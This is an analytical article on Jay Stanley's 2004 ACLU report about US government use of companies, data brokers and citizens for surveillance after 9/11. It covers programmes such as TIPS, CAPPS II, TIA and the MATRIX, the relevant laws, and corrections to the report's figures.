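# Jay Stanley's "The Surveillance-Industrial Complex" (ACLU, 2004)

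## What the report is and the law it responded to

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaigning and litigating organisation, published Jay Stanley's report *The Surveillance-Industrial Complex* on 9 August 2004. Stanley argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US government was enlisting companies and private citizens to watch Americans. He calls this conscription, a word he stretches to cover friendly requests and purchases as well as legal orders.

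Stanley was then communications director of the ACLU's Technology and Liberty Program. In the foreword, Anthony Romero, the ACLU's executive director, introduced the report as the twelfth in a series on civil liberties since the September 11 attacks. The report has 38 pages and 131 endnotes. Stanley wrote it for the general public, partly to recruit supporters. Romero ends the foreword by asking readers to join the ACLU's effort, and one of the report's conclusions is largely a list of the ACLU's lawsuits and campaigns.

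Stanley's report has four parts. The first covers government programmes that recruited individuals to report anything suspicious. The second, longer part covers the recruitment of companies and the ways agencies get customer records, from requesting them to compelling companies to hand them over. The third, on mass data use, covers data mining, the computer search of large collections of records for patterns thought to identify suspects, and data brokers, companies that compile and sell records about people (Stanley calls them "data aggregators"). The fourth covers companies that lobby for more surveillance. Stanley draws six conclusions: that government and corporate power, which ought to check each other, are becoming aligned; that mass surveillance threatens freedom more than it threatens terrorists; that the courts must catch up with technology; that the ACLU is leading the fight; that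 individuals must act to cut off the supply of personal data; and that Americans should take nothing for granted.

### The third obstacle

Stanley and Barry Steinhardt, the director of the Technology and Liberty Program, had laid much of the groundwork eighteen months earlier in *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*, published in January 2003. The monster was surveillance technology, such as cameras, databases and phones that report their location, and the chains were the laws that restrain its use. They thought the government was loosening those laws just when they needed tightening. In the ACLU's press release (2003), Steinhardt said that only inherited legal and political institutions still stood between Americans and a full surveillance society. Stanley and Steinhardt later reprinted the 2003 report in *Even Bigger, Even Weaker* (2007) and described the 2004 report as its follow-up.

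The 2003 report states flatly that no technical barrier to George Orwell's Big Brother remained. That was too strong even by the report's own notes, one of which cites a 2002 US military trial of face recognition. When set to keep false alarms reasonably low, the system had less than a one-in-five chance of identifying a person in its database.

In 2004 Stanley took both trends as given and added a third obstacle, the number of people a state can hire, pay and organise to do the watching. He writes of the "ratio of watchers to watched"; political scientists call the underlying limit state administrative capacity. He claims that the government gets round this limit by using other people's staff and machines. Banks, airlines, truck drivers and data brokers gather the information, often at their own expense, and government agencies use it.

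Little of the report's material was new. In 2003, Stanley and Steinhardt had already described the government's abandoned plan to recruit utility workers and letter carriers as informants, and an $8 million Justice Department contract with the data broker ChoicePoint. They had also pointed out, in one paragraph, that the FBI could buy information that the law discouraged it from compiling. A year and a half later, Stanley built this report around that point.

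### The gap in the law

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the files that federal agencies may keep on individuals. An agency may hold personal information only if it is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order, and it must publish a notice of each system of records. It may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and worship, unless the person consents, a statute allows it or the records pertain to authorised law enforcement. Police and intelligence agencies can exempt many of their systems from the relevance rule.

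Stanley describes the Act in two incompatible ways. Early on he calls it "riddled with exceptions and loopholes" and says it restricts police dossiers on people not suspected of wrongdoing. Seventeen pages later he writes that it "banned" the government from keeping information on citizens who are not the targets of investigations. The first description is right, and a reader who takes the Act for a flat ban will overestimate what an agency gains by buying data instead of compiling it.

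The Act applies to records that an agency controls or that a contractor keeps on its behalf. Stanley explains in an endnote that it covers subcontractors who directly perform the government's work, but not companies that collect data for their own reasons. A broker can therefore compile files on millions of households for marketers without meeting any of the Act's requirements, and an FBI agent with access to the broker's database can look people up in it.

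The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not close this gap. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court extended the Amendment to telephone wiretaps, which it had excluded for almost forty years. Since then, the usual test has been whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Court generally found no such expectation in records held by a business. It held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank customer had none in cheques and deposit slips, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it reached the same result for the numbers a caller dials. It reasoned that people who hand information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. As the doctrine stood in 2004, an agency that asked a company for its customer records, or paid for them, generally did not violate the Fourth Amendment.

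Stanley objects on historical grounds. When the Amendment was written to protect "houses" and "effects", people kept their financial papers at home and often received medical care there too. Companies now hold the same records on their servers, where the records lack the strong protection that the home still has. This is a good argument about what the Amendment was for, but Stanley overstates how far the doctrine had gone. He lists medical and library records alongside financial ones as material in which the Court recognised no privacy, but *Miller* and *Smith* concerned a bank and a telephone company. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a case about a public hospital that passed patients' drug tests to the police, the Court said that patients could reasonably expect their results not to go to outsiders without their consent.

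Congress had also passed laws that filled parts of the gap. Stanley and Steinhardt list a strong law on video rental records, a far weaker one on medical records, a law covering children under 13 online, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which lets financial companies sell most customer data unless the customer files an objection. No similar law covered the companies that run airline reservation systems. The Patriot Act of 2001 had also widened the government's power to demand business records, so a company that refused to give or sell its data might have to hand it over anyway.

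### Operation Shamrock

Stanley's main precedent for this is a Cold War programme called Operation Shamrock. He takes the story from James Bamford, a journalist who wrote two histories of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic eavesdropping service. In 1945 the government appealed to the patriotism of the presidents of the big telegraph companies, Western Union, RCA and ITT, and they agreed to hand over daily copies of the cables entering and leaving the United States. They did so even though they knew it was illegal and their own lawyers advised against it. The NSA, founded in 1952, inherited the arrangement.

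After the companies computerised in the 1960s, the NSA could search each day's traffic by keyword. It increasingly scanned the cables for targets on long lists supplied by other agencies, which came to include anti-war protesters, civil rights protesters and Quakers. The programme ended in 1975, during congressional investigations of the intelligence agencies.

Shamrock is good evidence that companies will cooperate without being forced to, and that data collected for one purpose will be used for others once it becomes easy to search. It fits the legal argument less well. The telegraph companies broke the law and had to keep it secret, but much of what Stanley describes in 2004 was legal and didn't need to be hidden, such as an agency buying a subscription from a data broker.

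The report also describes a smaller case in Los Angeles, where police were ordered to destroy thousands of files on political activists after revelations of domestic spying in the 1970s. In 1983 the files were found in the garage of a police detective, who had been sharing them with the Western Goals Foundation, a private anti-communist group. Western Goals built dossiers from them and circulated the information, much of it false, to local police forces, the FBI and the CIA, so information that police were supposed to have destroyed was returning to law enforcement through a private group.

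### The phrase

Stanley defines the surveillance-industrial complex only on the report's last page, as "the conjunction of an immense security establishment and a large data industry". He adapted the wording from President Eisenhower's farewell address of 17 January 1961, which warned of the "conjunction of an immense military establishment and a large arms industry" that Eisenhower called the military-industrial complex.

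The parallel with arms makers fits some of these companies better than others. Arms makers live off government contracts and so press for more of them, and the defence contractors and data brokers in Stanley's chapter on lobbying behave in much the same way. But the data brokers built their businesses serving marketers, and banks that must report on their customers at their own expense have no such reason to lobby. Stanley concedes that nobody can yet tell how far lobbying drove the growth of surveillance and how far companies were only competing for money that was already available. Steinhardt used the phrase more loosely in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *A Warning From the ACLU* (2004), where he included both the banks that the law obliges to report and the companies that hand over data willingly. In that sense the term covers almost any flow of private data to the state, whoever profits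 from it.

Two related terms have different meanings. A *surveillance society*, a term scholars had used since the 1980s, is the result Stanley fears, a country in which somebody records most of what people do and can retrieve it. *Surveillance capitalism*, which Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book made famous, is the collection of personal data for profit, and it doesn't require a government customer. The terms sometimes overlap. "Surveillance Capitalism", a 2014 essay in *Monthly Review*, treats corporate marketing and the military-industrial complex as the two supports of the post-war American economy.

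Whether Stanley coined "surveillance-industrial complex" is uncertain. He does not claim to have done so, and he presents it as an update of Eisenhower. By 2004 writers had been filling in the blank before "-industrial complex" for decades, with "medical" and "prison" among others, so an earlier user may well exist. Scholars took the phrase up later. Ben Hayes used it as the title of a chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of Surveillance Studies* (2012), and Kirstie Ball and Laureen Snider gave it to a book of essays in 2013, with the subtitle *A Political Economy of Surveillance*. Campaigners have bent it back towards its source, as in Privacy SOS's *What would President Eisenhower say about our military-surveillance industrial complex?*

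### Reception and the no-spy pledge

Wired News and NBC News covered the report that August. *The Eyes Have It*, a review in The Village Voice, found the tone "very 'ACLU'" and likely to put off readers who were not already supporters. It judged the report mainly a compilation of existing news items and other groups' discoveries, but referred sceptics to the endnotes for documents that are hard to dispute. That seems fair. The notes cite mostly newspapers, agency web pages and a few books, so each item in the report is about as reliable as the journalism behind it. The ACLU's few finds of its own include a list of the FBI's national security letters (demands for records that need no judge's approval), which the government had blacked out so heavily that it showed little more than that the list was six pages long.

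Specialists liked the report but were not surprised by it. *American Civil Liberties Union : Combatting The Surveillance Industrial Complex* (2004), a post on a privacy lawyer's blog, privacylawyer.ca, called the ACLU's position "no surprise" and the report "an interesting read". In *ACLU to companies*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Elizabeth Rader (2004) thought the concept was hardly front-page news but that the ACLU had documented and quantified the problem well.

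Rader was more interested in the campaign that came with the report. Two weeks earlier, the ACLU had released a comic online video in which a pizza parlour employee takes an order while reading the caller's medical records, library loans and credit card purchases. The employee sees that the caller recently bought 42-inch trousers and suggests the sprout sandwich. The ACLU released the report with a request that large companies take a "no-spy pledge". Signatories would promise not to give customer information to the government voluntarily, but could still obey subpoenas and other legal orders. The ACLU's website helped consumers write to the companies, and Steinhardt, in the launch release, urged consumers to take their business elsewhere if a company would not defend their privacy.

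The ACLU's branches gave different counts of the companies on the list. The Rhode Island branch named the pharmacy chain CVS and 20 others, the Virginia branch counted 23 in all, and the Missouri branch's *New Report Shows Government Using Businesses to Collect Personal Data* mentioned Enterprise Rent-A-Car and 25 others. The companies were listed because they were big. The Rhode Island branch said it had no reason to believe CVS, or most of the rest, had given the government anything.

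*Privacy Advocates Ask Retailers to Guard Personal Data* (Carlson, 2004), a trade-press article of 23 August, reports the only two responses to the pledge on record. Enterprise had received "a handful" of e-mails. Its spokeswoman said that the company protected its customers' privacy but had to comply with subpoenas, which the pledge allowed. A spokeswoman for Cendant, the parent of Avis and Budget, said, "We give whatever the law enforcement agencies request of us," whether or not the law required it. No company is known to have signed the pledge.

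Rader preferred the idea of a voluntary pledge to regulation, but doubted that this one would bind anybody. Companies already promised to share data only with "partners" and "affiliates", she wrote, and then affiliated with anyone who paid them. Somebody would have to check that they kept their word. Stanley's own account also implies that a retailer could keep the pledge, which covered what it gave the government, while selling the same records to a data broker with government clients. Consumers could not boycott the broker, since most had never heard of it and had bought nothing from it.

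## How the government enlisted citizens and companies

Stanley describes dozens of programmes, including some in which officials only asked for help and others in which regulators could fine companies that failed to give it. He was writing in the summer of 2004, as the government was cancelling or renaming several of the largest programmes.

### Asking citizens

In January 2002 the Justice Department announced the Terrorism Information and Prevention System, or Operation TIPS. The department wanted truck drivers, letter carriers, train conductors, utility workers and others to report any "unusual or suspicious activity." A pilot would have recruited one million informants in ten cities. Stanley calculated that this would be one in 24 residents, assuming the government chose the ten largest cities, which had a combined population of 23.9 million.

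For comparison, Stanley cites the East German secret police, the Stasi, which had 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants, "as many as one in every 50 citizens". That ratio is wrong, because East Germany had about 16 million people, which makes 170,000 informants roughly one in 95. It approaches one in 50 only if the staff are included and children are left out.

TIPS caused outrage mainly because many recruits worked in other people's homes. The government quickly dropped those workers from the plan, and Congress banned the rest of the program through the Homeland Security Act of November 2002.

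Similar programmes survived. Highway Watch, which the Department of Homeland Security funded, taught truck drivers to report dangers to a central dispatcher. It called the country's three million drivers "a potential army of eyes and ears". The Coast Guard asked boaters to report people fishing in unusual places. Police near Cincinnati trained estate agents, and the Pentagon collected unverified tips in a database called Talon.

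Most of these programmes recruited people who watch public places, such as truckers and fishermen, whereas TIPS had failed because it included workers who see inside homes, such as cable technicians. The programme closest to TIPS was in Orange County, Florida, where police planned to train cable workers and others to look for evidence of terrorism, drug trafficking or child pornography in private homes. Stanley claims that President Bush confirmed that a coast-watching programme in Maine did "exactly what Congress banned". But Bush praised it as an innovative "TIP" programme in April 2002, months before the ban.

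The report has better evidence about the quality of the tips. An Ohio county gave residents Homeland Security material with instructions to look out for any unfamiliar "beggar, demonstrator, shoe shiner, fruit or food vendor". A Coast Guard website listed distributing "Anti-American pamphlets" as suspicious. A Virginia police official told the Chicago Tribune that callers were reporting people who looked Middle Eastern and were using a library computer. Stanley could not establish what most of the programmes did with a tip about an innocent person, or whether they ever deleted the name.

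The Pentagon closed Talon in 2007 after journalists found that it held reports on anti-war protests. Highway Watch lost its federal funding to a similar programme in 2008. The government kept asking the public to report suspicious activity, and in 2010 Homeland Security adopted "If You See Something, Say Something" as the slogan of a national campaign.

### Asking companies

Agencies often got customer records just by asking. In May 2002 the Professional Association of Diving Instructors gave the FBI a disk with the names and addresses of about two million people, nearly every American who had learned to scuba dive in the previous three years. In a 2001 survey, 195 colleges and universities reported giving the FBI private information about students, 172 of them without waiting for a subpoena. Stanley suggests that some companies felt patriotic, some were eager to please, and some feared that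 refusing would draw scrutiny from regulators.

Airlines handed over the largest sets of records. JetBlue gave more than five million records to a Pentagon subcontractor, which combined them with personal files bought from the data broker Acxiom. According to Açık Radyo's *Big Business Becoming Big Brother*, a repost of a 2004 news article, the subcontractor was Torch Concepts, the files included Social Security numbers and incomes, and the purpose was to test a planned passenger-screening system called CAPPS II. The Army said instead that the purpose was to protect military bases.

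When the JetBlue story broke, Northwest Airlines said that it had not shared its passengers' records, but a few months later it turned out to have given millions of them to NASA. American Airlines admitted in April 2004 that it had shared 1.2 million records with the Transportation Security Administration and four research companies. In May, the largest airlines admitted that after the September 11 attacks they had given the FBI up to a year's worth of records. Stanley writes that in every case the aim was to look for suspicious patterns, not to solve a particular crime. That claim is hard to accept for the FBI's request, since the FBI was then investigating the hijackings.

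CAPPS II would have made this sharing compulsory. Airlines would have collected each passenger's full name, address, telephone number and date of birth at booking. The government would then have run a background check and rated the passenger green, yellow or red, with red the highest risk. Stanley worried about the booking data as much as the ratings. Reservation systems in 2004 could not show whether the John Doe on one flight was the Jonathan Doe on another. With standard identity details in every booking, anyone who held the data could compile a passenger's lifetime travel history.

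Tom Ridge, the Homeland Security secretary, signalled the end of CAPPS II in July 2004, and the government announced its replacement, Secure Flight, within weeks of the ACLU report. Secure Flight began checking passengers in 2009. It compares their names, dates of birth and sex with government watch lists. It does not use colour ratings, but it did introduce the standard identity details that Stanley expected.

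InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private companies, gave voluntary help a permanent organization. It had more than 10,000 members in 79 local chapters and kept the list of participating companies secret. Its website described it as a way to pass on security alerts and report hacking. But several members told the Cleveland Plain Dealer that they had also received a list of websites that terrorists used, and were checking whether anyone on their networks visited them. Two FBI agents denied this, but the chairwoman of InfraGard's national board told the paper, "I have the list with me." InfraGard was still running two decades later.

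### Buying records

Government agencies could buy personal data instead of asking companies to volunteer it. The data broker ChoicePoint claimed contracts with at least 35 government agencies. Its $8 million contract with the Justice Department let FBI agents search its database, and its other customers included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals Service and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Brokers could supply a person's financial reports, vehicle records and criminal history, and information on relatives and neighbours. Some local police subscribed to services that listed a suspect's past roommates.

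Stanley presents these purchases as part of the government's new demand for data after September 11. Yet one of his sources for the ChoicePoint contracts is a Wall Street Journal article from April 2001, so the FBI was a customer before the attacks. This weakens his explanation for the purchases but supports his point about the Privacy Act, because agencies evidently found buying data worthwhile even before the war on terrorism.

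In 2005, ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to identity thieves posing as legitimate businesses. The parent company of LexisNexis, another large data company, bought ChoicePoint in 2008.

Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research programme, was meant to search commercial records in bulk. Its director, John Poindexter, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, hoped that computers could find "signatures" of terrorist planning in what he called "the transaction space", which included financial, medical, travel, housing and communications records. Companies held much of this data. Analysts were to search the separate databases "as if they were one centralized database". In a May 2002 e-mail, a member of the programme suggested that Acxiom could build a "mega-scale database" of commercial transactions.

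The idea for TIA came from Syntek, an engineering company where Poindexter was a vice president before he took charge of the programme at the Pentagon. Congress cut off TIA's funding in 2003. Some of the research continued under the Pentagon's secret budget, and journalists later traced parts of it to the NSA.

The MATRIX, or Multi-State Antiterrorism Information Exchange, was a state-level system that also began with a company. In 2001 the founder of Seisint, a Florida data broker, took the idea to the Florida police. The system combined participating states' records with a Seisint database that supposedly held more than 20 billion records, and Seisint received over $9.2 million in federal grants to supply the commercial data. Sixteen states at one time agreed to join, but at least two-thirds of them had left by March 2004, after press coverage and a series of ACLU public records requests.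 The MATRIX closed in April 2005 when its federal funding ended. By then LexisNexis had bought Seisint for $775 million and could keep selling Seisint's search tools to police forces through separate contracts.

The government had other projects like these two. In May 2004 Congress's auditors counted at least four federal programmes that searched private-sector data for terrorists. The CIA and the NSA did not take part in the auditors' survey.

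### Ordering companies to hand over records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI get a secret court order for the records of any business, including libraries and bookshops. The order did not have to name a target, and the FBI could forbid the business to tell anyone about it. Stanley writes that judges had little oversight over these orders, which is fair, since they had to approve any application that met the law's requirements.

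A national security letter needs only the signature of an official in an FBI field office. Before 2001, the FBI could use the letters to get records only about suspected agents of a foreign power, and only from banks, credit agencies and communications companies. The Patriot Act required only that the records be relevant to an investigation, whether or not they were about a suspected agent. A law that Bush signed on 13 December 2003 added casinos, car dealers, jewellers and others to the businesses that could receive the letters.

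Later that month the FBI used the letters in Las Vegas. Hotels provided the names and personal details of everyone who stayed there between 22 December and New Year's Day, and the FBI also gathered records on people who flew in, rented a car or truck, or used a storage facility. The records covered an estimated 270,000 people, and the FBI had no individual grounds to suspect them. Stanley took the story from the Las Vegas Review-Journal, which relied on unnamed sources, so the number is rough.

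Stanley's other evidence that the government was "fishing" with its new powers is weaker. He reports that BellSouth, a telephone company, received about 16,000 subpoenas and 636 court orders for customer information in 2002. But police used subpoenas long before the Patriot Act, and he gives no figures from earlier years for comparison.

Two years after the report, the NSA began using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Congress ended that in 2015 with a law that also barred the FBI from using national security letters for bulk collection. Section 215 expired in 2020, but national security letters remain in use. In 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general found widespread misuse of them.

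In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to design their networks so that police could tap them. Stanley compares this to requiring a police peephole in every new house. In 2004 the FBI was pressing to extend the law to broadband and internet telephone calls, and regulators agreed the following year.

### Reporting on customers

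Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks report certain customer transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, without waiting for a request. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, distinguishes the two main kinds of report. A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing seems suspicious. It files a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like a sign of crime, for example when a customer seems to be splitting up deposits to stay under $10,000.

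Stanley mixes these up with a third report. He writes that the Patriot Act "dramatically expanded" the banks' duty, so that any shop owner, plumber or consultant who receives $10,000 or more in cash must file a "Suspicious Activity Report". Such businesses actually file a different form, Form 8300, and only for sums above $10,000. They have had to do so since 1 January 1985, according to the IRS's *Form 8300 History and Law* (2026). In 2001 Section 365 of the Patriot Act added a parallel duty to report the same payments to FinCEN, and a single copy of the form satisfies both duties. The Act therefore changed who received the reports much more than who had to file them. Suspicious activity reports also predate the Act, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces their statutory basis to 1992.

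An older edition of the IRS manual suggests that the confusion may have arisen because a trader can also file Form 8300 voluntarily when a payment seems suspicious. A trader who is required to file the form must tell the customer in writing by the following January, but a bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report.

Stanley's inflation figure is also wrong, though the mistake understates his case. He argues that the government had in effect lowered the $10,000 threshold by never adjusting it for inflation, and he calculates that $10,000 in 2004 was worth only $2,625 in 1970 money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2021) gives an average index of 38.8 for 1970 and 188.9 for 2004, which makes the correct figure about $2,054. The threshold had therefore lost nearly 80 per cent of its value, rather than the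 nearly 75 he gives. His figure for 1932, $855, should be about $725. He also assumes that the threshold dates from the 1970 Act, but the Treasury set it by regulation in 1972, as GAO points out. In 1972 money, the figure is about $2,210.

He was right about the principle. The reporting threshold is still $10,000, and GAO calculated that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million currency transaction reports in the ten years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's search portal. Many agencies consider the reports an important source, but nobody in law enforcement appears to have read the reports on the great majority of customers whose names went to the Treasury.

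The government is now moving to loosen some reporting rules and tighten others. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds, and congress.wiki's *STREAMLINE Act* describes a bill that would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and index it to inflation. Meanwhile, Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) reports that FinCEN is requiring some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

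Section 314 of the Patriot Act created a new way to search every bank for a named person. FinCEN passes the name from an agency to financial institutions, which check their records and report any match. Stanley calls these "Google searches" and overstates their reach when he says that they put every transaction in the country at the government's fingertips. FinCEN (2025) describes a service for finding a suspect's accounts and recent transactions, and an investigator who wants the underlying documents still needs a subpoena or another legal order. According to an official notice, *OMB control number*, the agency in a money-laundering case must also certify that the matter is significant and that ordinary methods have failed.

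The number of searches has not been large either. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) reports 9,091 requests between late 2002 and June 2026, fewer than 400 a year. Stanley also wrote that "any arm of government" with a law enforcement function could order a search. Only federal agencies could do so in 2004, but in 2010 the Treasury opened the system to state, local and some foreign police.

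Stanley has better evidence that a power justified as counterterrorism soon served other purposes. The government searched for 962 suspects in 2003, and two-thirds of the documents it obtained were for money-laundering cases with no apparent link to terrorism. Suspicious activity reports show the same pattern today. Anthony (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, told Congress that only 0.013 per cent of them cited terrorism. Anthony criticizes the whole system, and a rare crime will always make up a small share of reports, but most of what banks report still concerns other matters.

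### Watch lists

Section 326 of the Patriot Act requires financial institutions to verify the name, address, date of birth and identifying number of anyone who opens an account, and to keep the identity records for five years after the account closes. They must also check customers against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. Stanley attributes nearly all such screening to this section, including checks by jewellers, pawnbrokers and families selling a house. But much of it came from older Treasury sanctions rules, which forbid everyone in the United States from doing business with the people they name.

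Stanley's main point about watch lists, whichever law is behind them, is that they make companies act against their customers. When an airline hands over its bookings or a bank reports a deposit, any harm to the customer depends on what officials do next. With a watch list, the government sends out names, and the company itself closes the account, blocks the payment or turns the passenger away. Stanley compares such companies to sheriff's deputies. The companies punish people whom no court has convicted, and the clerk who applies the list usually doesn't know why a name is on it.

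Software made it routine for companies to check their customers against government lists. A ChoicePoint subsidiary sold a program called Homeland Tracker that compared a company's customer files with the lists and let the company "scan, block or reject" transactions. The program also helped companies build their own "accept and deny lists". More than 50 companies sold similar products, and in one survey 83 per cent of financial companies used one to screen for listed names.

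The government could share names with companies much more easily than it could withdraw them. After September 11, in what became known as Project Lookout, the FBI gave companies a list of hundreds of people it was looking for, many of whom it only wanted to interview. The list picked up errors as companies passed it on, and some began checking their customers against it. The FBI admitted that it could no longer remove innocent people from the list because it did not know who had copies. Project Lookout is stronger evidence than the case of Hossam Algabri, a US citizen whose account Fleet Bank closed in 2002. Stanley blames a watch list, but the bank told Algabri only that it had targeted him for "suspicious activity", which could refer to his transactions.

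The lists were also smaller than Stanley believed. He cites news reports of millions of names, but the FBI's consolidated terrorist watch list held about 158,000 records in June 2004 and about 755,000 by 2007. He was right that people on the no-fly list had no real means of appeal. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled in an ACLU case that the government's procedure for challenging a listing was unconstitutional. The following year, the government began telling Americans who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list.

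## Why the report says outsourced surveillance escapes its limits

Stanley never sets out his main argument in one place. Parts of it are in the introduction, parts in a half-page on the advantages of private surveillance and parts in the first conclusion. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A government cannot hire enough people to watch a population of hundreds of millions.
2. Companies already hold most of the details of people's lives.
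3. Companies are largely free of the rules that restrain agencies, namely the Privacy Act, the Freedom of Information Act (which lets anyone request a federal agency's records) and oversight by Congress.
4. Government and corporate power, which ought to check each other, are becoming aligned.

A government that gets companies to watch people on its behalf can therefore do more surveillance than it could afford or legally carry out on its own.

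Even Stanley's opponents accepted that companies held the data. A few months before the ACLU report came out, Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, attacked privacy campaigners in a City Journal article, *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*. She wrote that Acxiom alone had 20 billion customer records covering 96 per cent of American households, and she wanted counterterrorism researchers to be free to test such data. Stanley cites a similar database, Abacus Direct, in which more than 1,700 companies pooled records of 3.5 billion purchases. The other three premises are more open to dispute.

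### Six advantages for the government

Stanley lists six advantages that a government gains by outsourcing surveillance. Three of them let it do more with its staff and budget. It gains access to companies' databases. It can combine scattered reports into a picture that no agency could assemble alone, which Stanley calls "distributed surveillance" or "swarm intelligence". And companies pay much of the cost, which he calls a hidden "surveillance tax".

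Using a company's records is often the easiest way for the government to get around privacy laws, because those laws mostly protect what people keep themselves. The government can also stay at "arm's length" from practices that would cause it legal or political trouble if its own staff carried them out.

The remaining advantage is psychological, because people become careful about what they say and do if anyone might be an informant. This advantage has little to do with the limits on surveillance, and it fits badly with the government keeping its distance. People grow cautious only if they suspect somebody is watching, whereas buying a data broker's files works best when nobody notices.

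None of the six shows that business and government want the same thing. Stanley has to establish that separately, mainly with evidence about lobbying.

### What the rules still cover

The Privacy Act is harder to escape through outsourcing than Stanley suggests. He concedes in an endnote that it covers contractors who do the government's work directly, though not the files a broker builds for its other customers. When an FBI agent copies a record from a broker's file into an FBI filing system, the Act also covers the copy, subject to the exemptions that police agencies can claim. Most of what data brokers sell still falls outside the Act.

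Stanley is right that nobody can send a freedom-of-information request to a data broker, but people can send one to the agency that deals with the broker, and some of his best evidence came from such requests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, used one to get the Pentagon e-mail about Acxiom's "mega-scale database", and the ACLU got documents on the MATRIX under state open-records laws. Outsiders cannot get the broker's own file this way, so they cannot check whether it is accurate.

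Stanley also overstates the companies' freedom from Congress. Committees can subpoena company executives, and Congress controls the money that agencies spend on data, which is how it ended Total Information Awareness. He makes a smaller error when he writes that private employees, unlike federal workers, can donate to political campaigns. Federal workers can donate too, though the law generally bars them from asking others for donations.

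Stanley gives two then-recent examples of surveillance run by private organisations. The Secret Service gave technical help and nearly $1.5 million to Image Data, a company that planned a national database of driving licence photographs. A person's picture would have appeared whenever they used a credit card or reached a security checkpoint. In Minnesota, a private association of police chiefs let officers search case files from around the state, which included witnesses, gun-permit applicants and people accused of something by a neighbour. Private ownership helped both projects start without much public debate, but Image Data's plan collapsed after an outcry, and privacy and security concerns repeatedly shut the Minnesota database down.

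An older and much longer-lasting example is the private archive that Ralph van Deman, a retired military intelligence officer, set up in California in 1929 with support from the Army, the state and private donors. It operated for more than 30 years, held 200,000 files on religious, labour, civil rights and other activists, and regularly exchanged them with federal and state intelligence agencies.

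Mac Donald made a more basic objection to the claim about legal limits in City Journal. She argued that the government was already entitled to companies' records, so searching them by computer would only make access faster. If a limit means something the law forbids, she is largely right, and an agency that buys data usually evades no limit. Stanley's point is better put as a complaint that the law no longer does what Congress intended in 1974. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a study by a committee of outside experts, supports that complaint. It concluded that investigators could get data that companies had already collected "with few strings attached", and could use powerful techniques on it while fully complying with the law.

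### Lobbyists and reluctant partners

Some companies wanted more surveillance. ChoicePoint spent $100,000 on lobbying in 2000 and more than $400,000 in 2002. Acxiom paid Wesley Clark, a retired general, $830,000 to help it win government contracts, and Clark lobbied the Treasury secretary and met Vice President Dick Cheney. A 2003 study counted 569 companies with registered homeland security lobbyists. One company sent Dallas-Fort Worth airport a sales pitch for face recognition on 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks.

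These figures show that companies wanted government money but not, as Stanley concedes, how far lobbying changed policy. "Homeland security" also covers vaccines, radiation detectors and fences, so many of the 569 companies may have had no interest in surveillance. His better evidence is that Total Information Awareness and the MATRIX both began as proposals from companies.

Stanley's figure for the size of the market is not credible. He writes that the government spent an estimated $115 billion on anti-terrorism research and development in 2003. The entire federal research budget, including defence, was only about that size, so the estimate must cover something much broader.

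Other evidence in the report weakens the case for an alliance. Stanley says that brokerages would have to spend up to $700 million over a few years to comply with the Patriot Act. Bank of America set up a six-person department to handle the government's demands, and BellSouth had 16 people doing so full time. The travel writer Edward Hasbrouck put the cost of rebuilding reservation systems for CAPPS II at $1 billion, and the airlines' trade association reported estimates of more than $2 billion. An association of business travel managers expected delays and denied boardings to cost business another $2 billion. New York's banking regulator had already fined Western Union $8 million for failing to report suspicious transactions.

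Most of these estimates come from people who opposed the rules or had to pay for them, so they are probably high. Still, companies facing such costs look more like victims than allies. Stanley partly acknowledges this in his first conclusion, where he says that some companies worry about privacy and others about costs.

Stanley could have reconciled the two sets of evidence by asking who receives the money. Part of what a brokerage spends on compliance goes to firms such as the ChoicePoint subsidiary that sold Homeland Tracker. A company that bears the cost of surveillance can also profit from it. Stanley notes that the airline reservation systems might eventually profit from selling the more detailed travel data that CAPPS II would have forced them to collect.

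Calling business as a whole "aligned" therefore overstates the evidence, which supports the weaker claim that few companies had both a reason to refuse the government and the means to do so. That is enough for Stanley's argument, which depends only on companies not resisting effectively.

### Companies that fight back

Rozenshtein (2018) challenges even the weaker claim, arguing in *Surveillance Intermediaries* that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook had become a real check on government surveillance. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, he had joined the Justice Department by the time he posted the article, so he was not speaking for the industry.

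Rozenshtein describes three ways companies resist: they refuse voluntary requests, insist on proper procedure and go to court; they design products that make surveillance harder; and they campaign for changes in the law. His leading example is Apple's 2016 challenge to a court order to help the FBI unlock a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review survey, adopted Rozenshtein's term and called the companies' power over requests for data "extraordinary".

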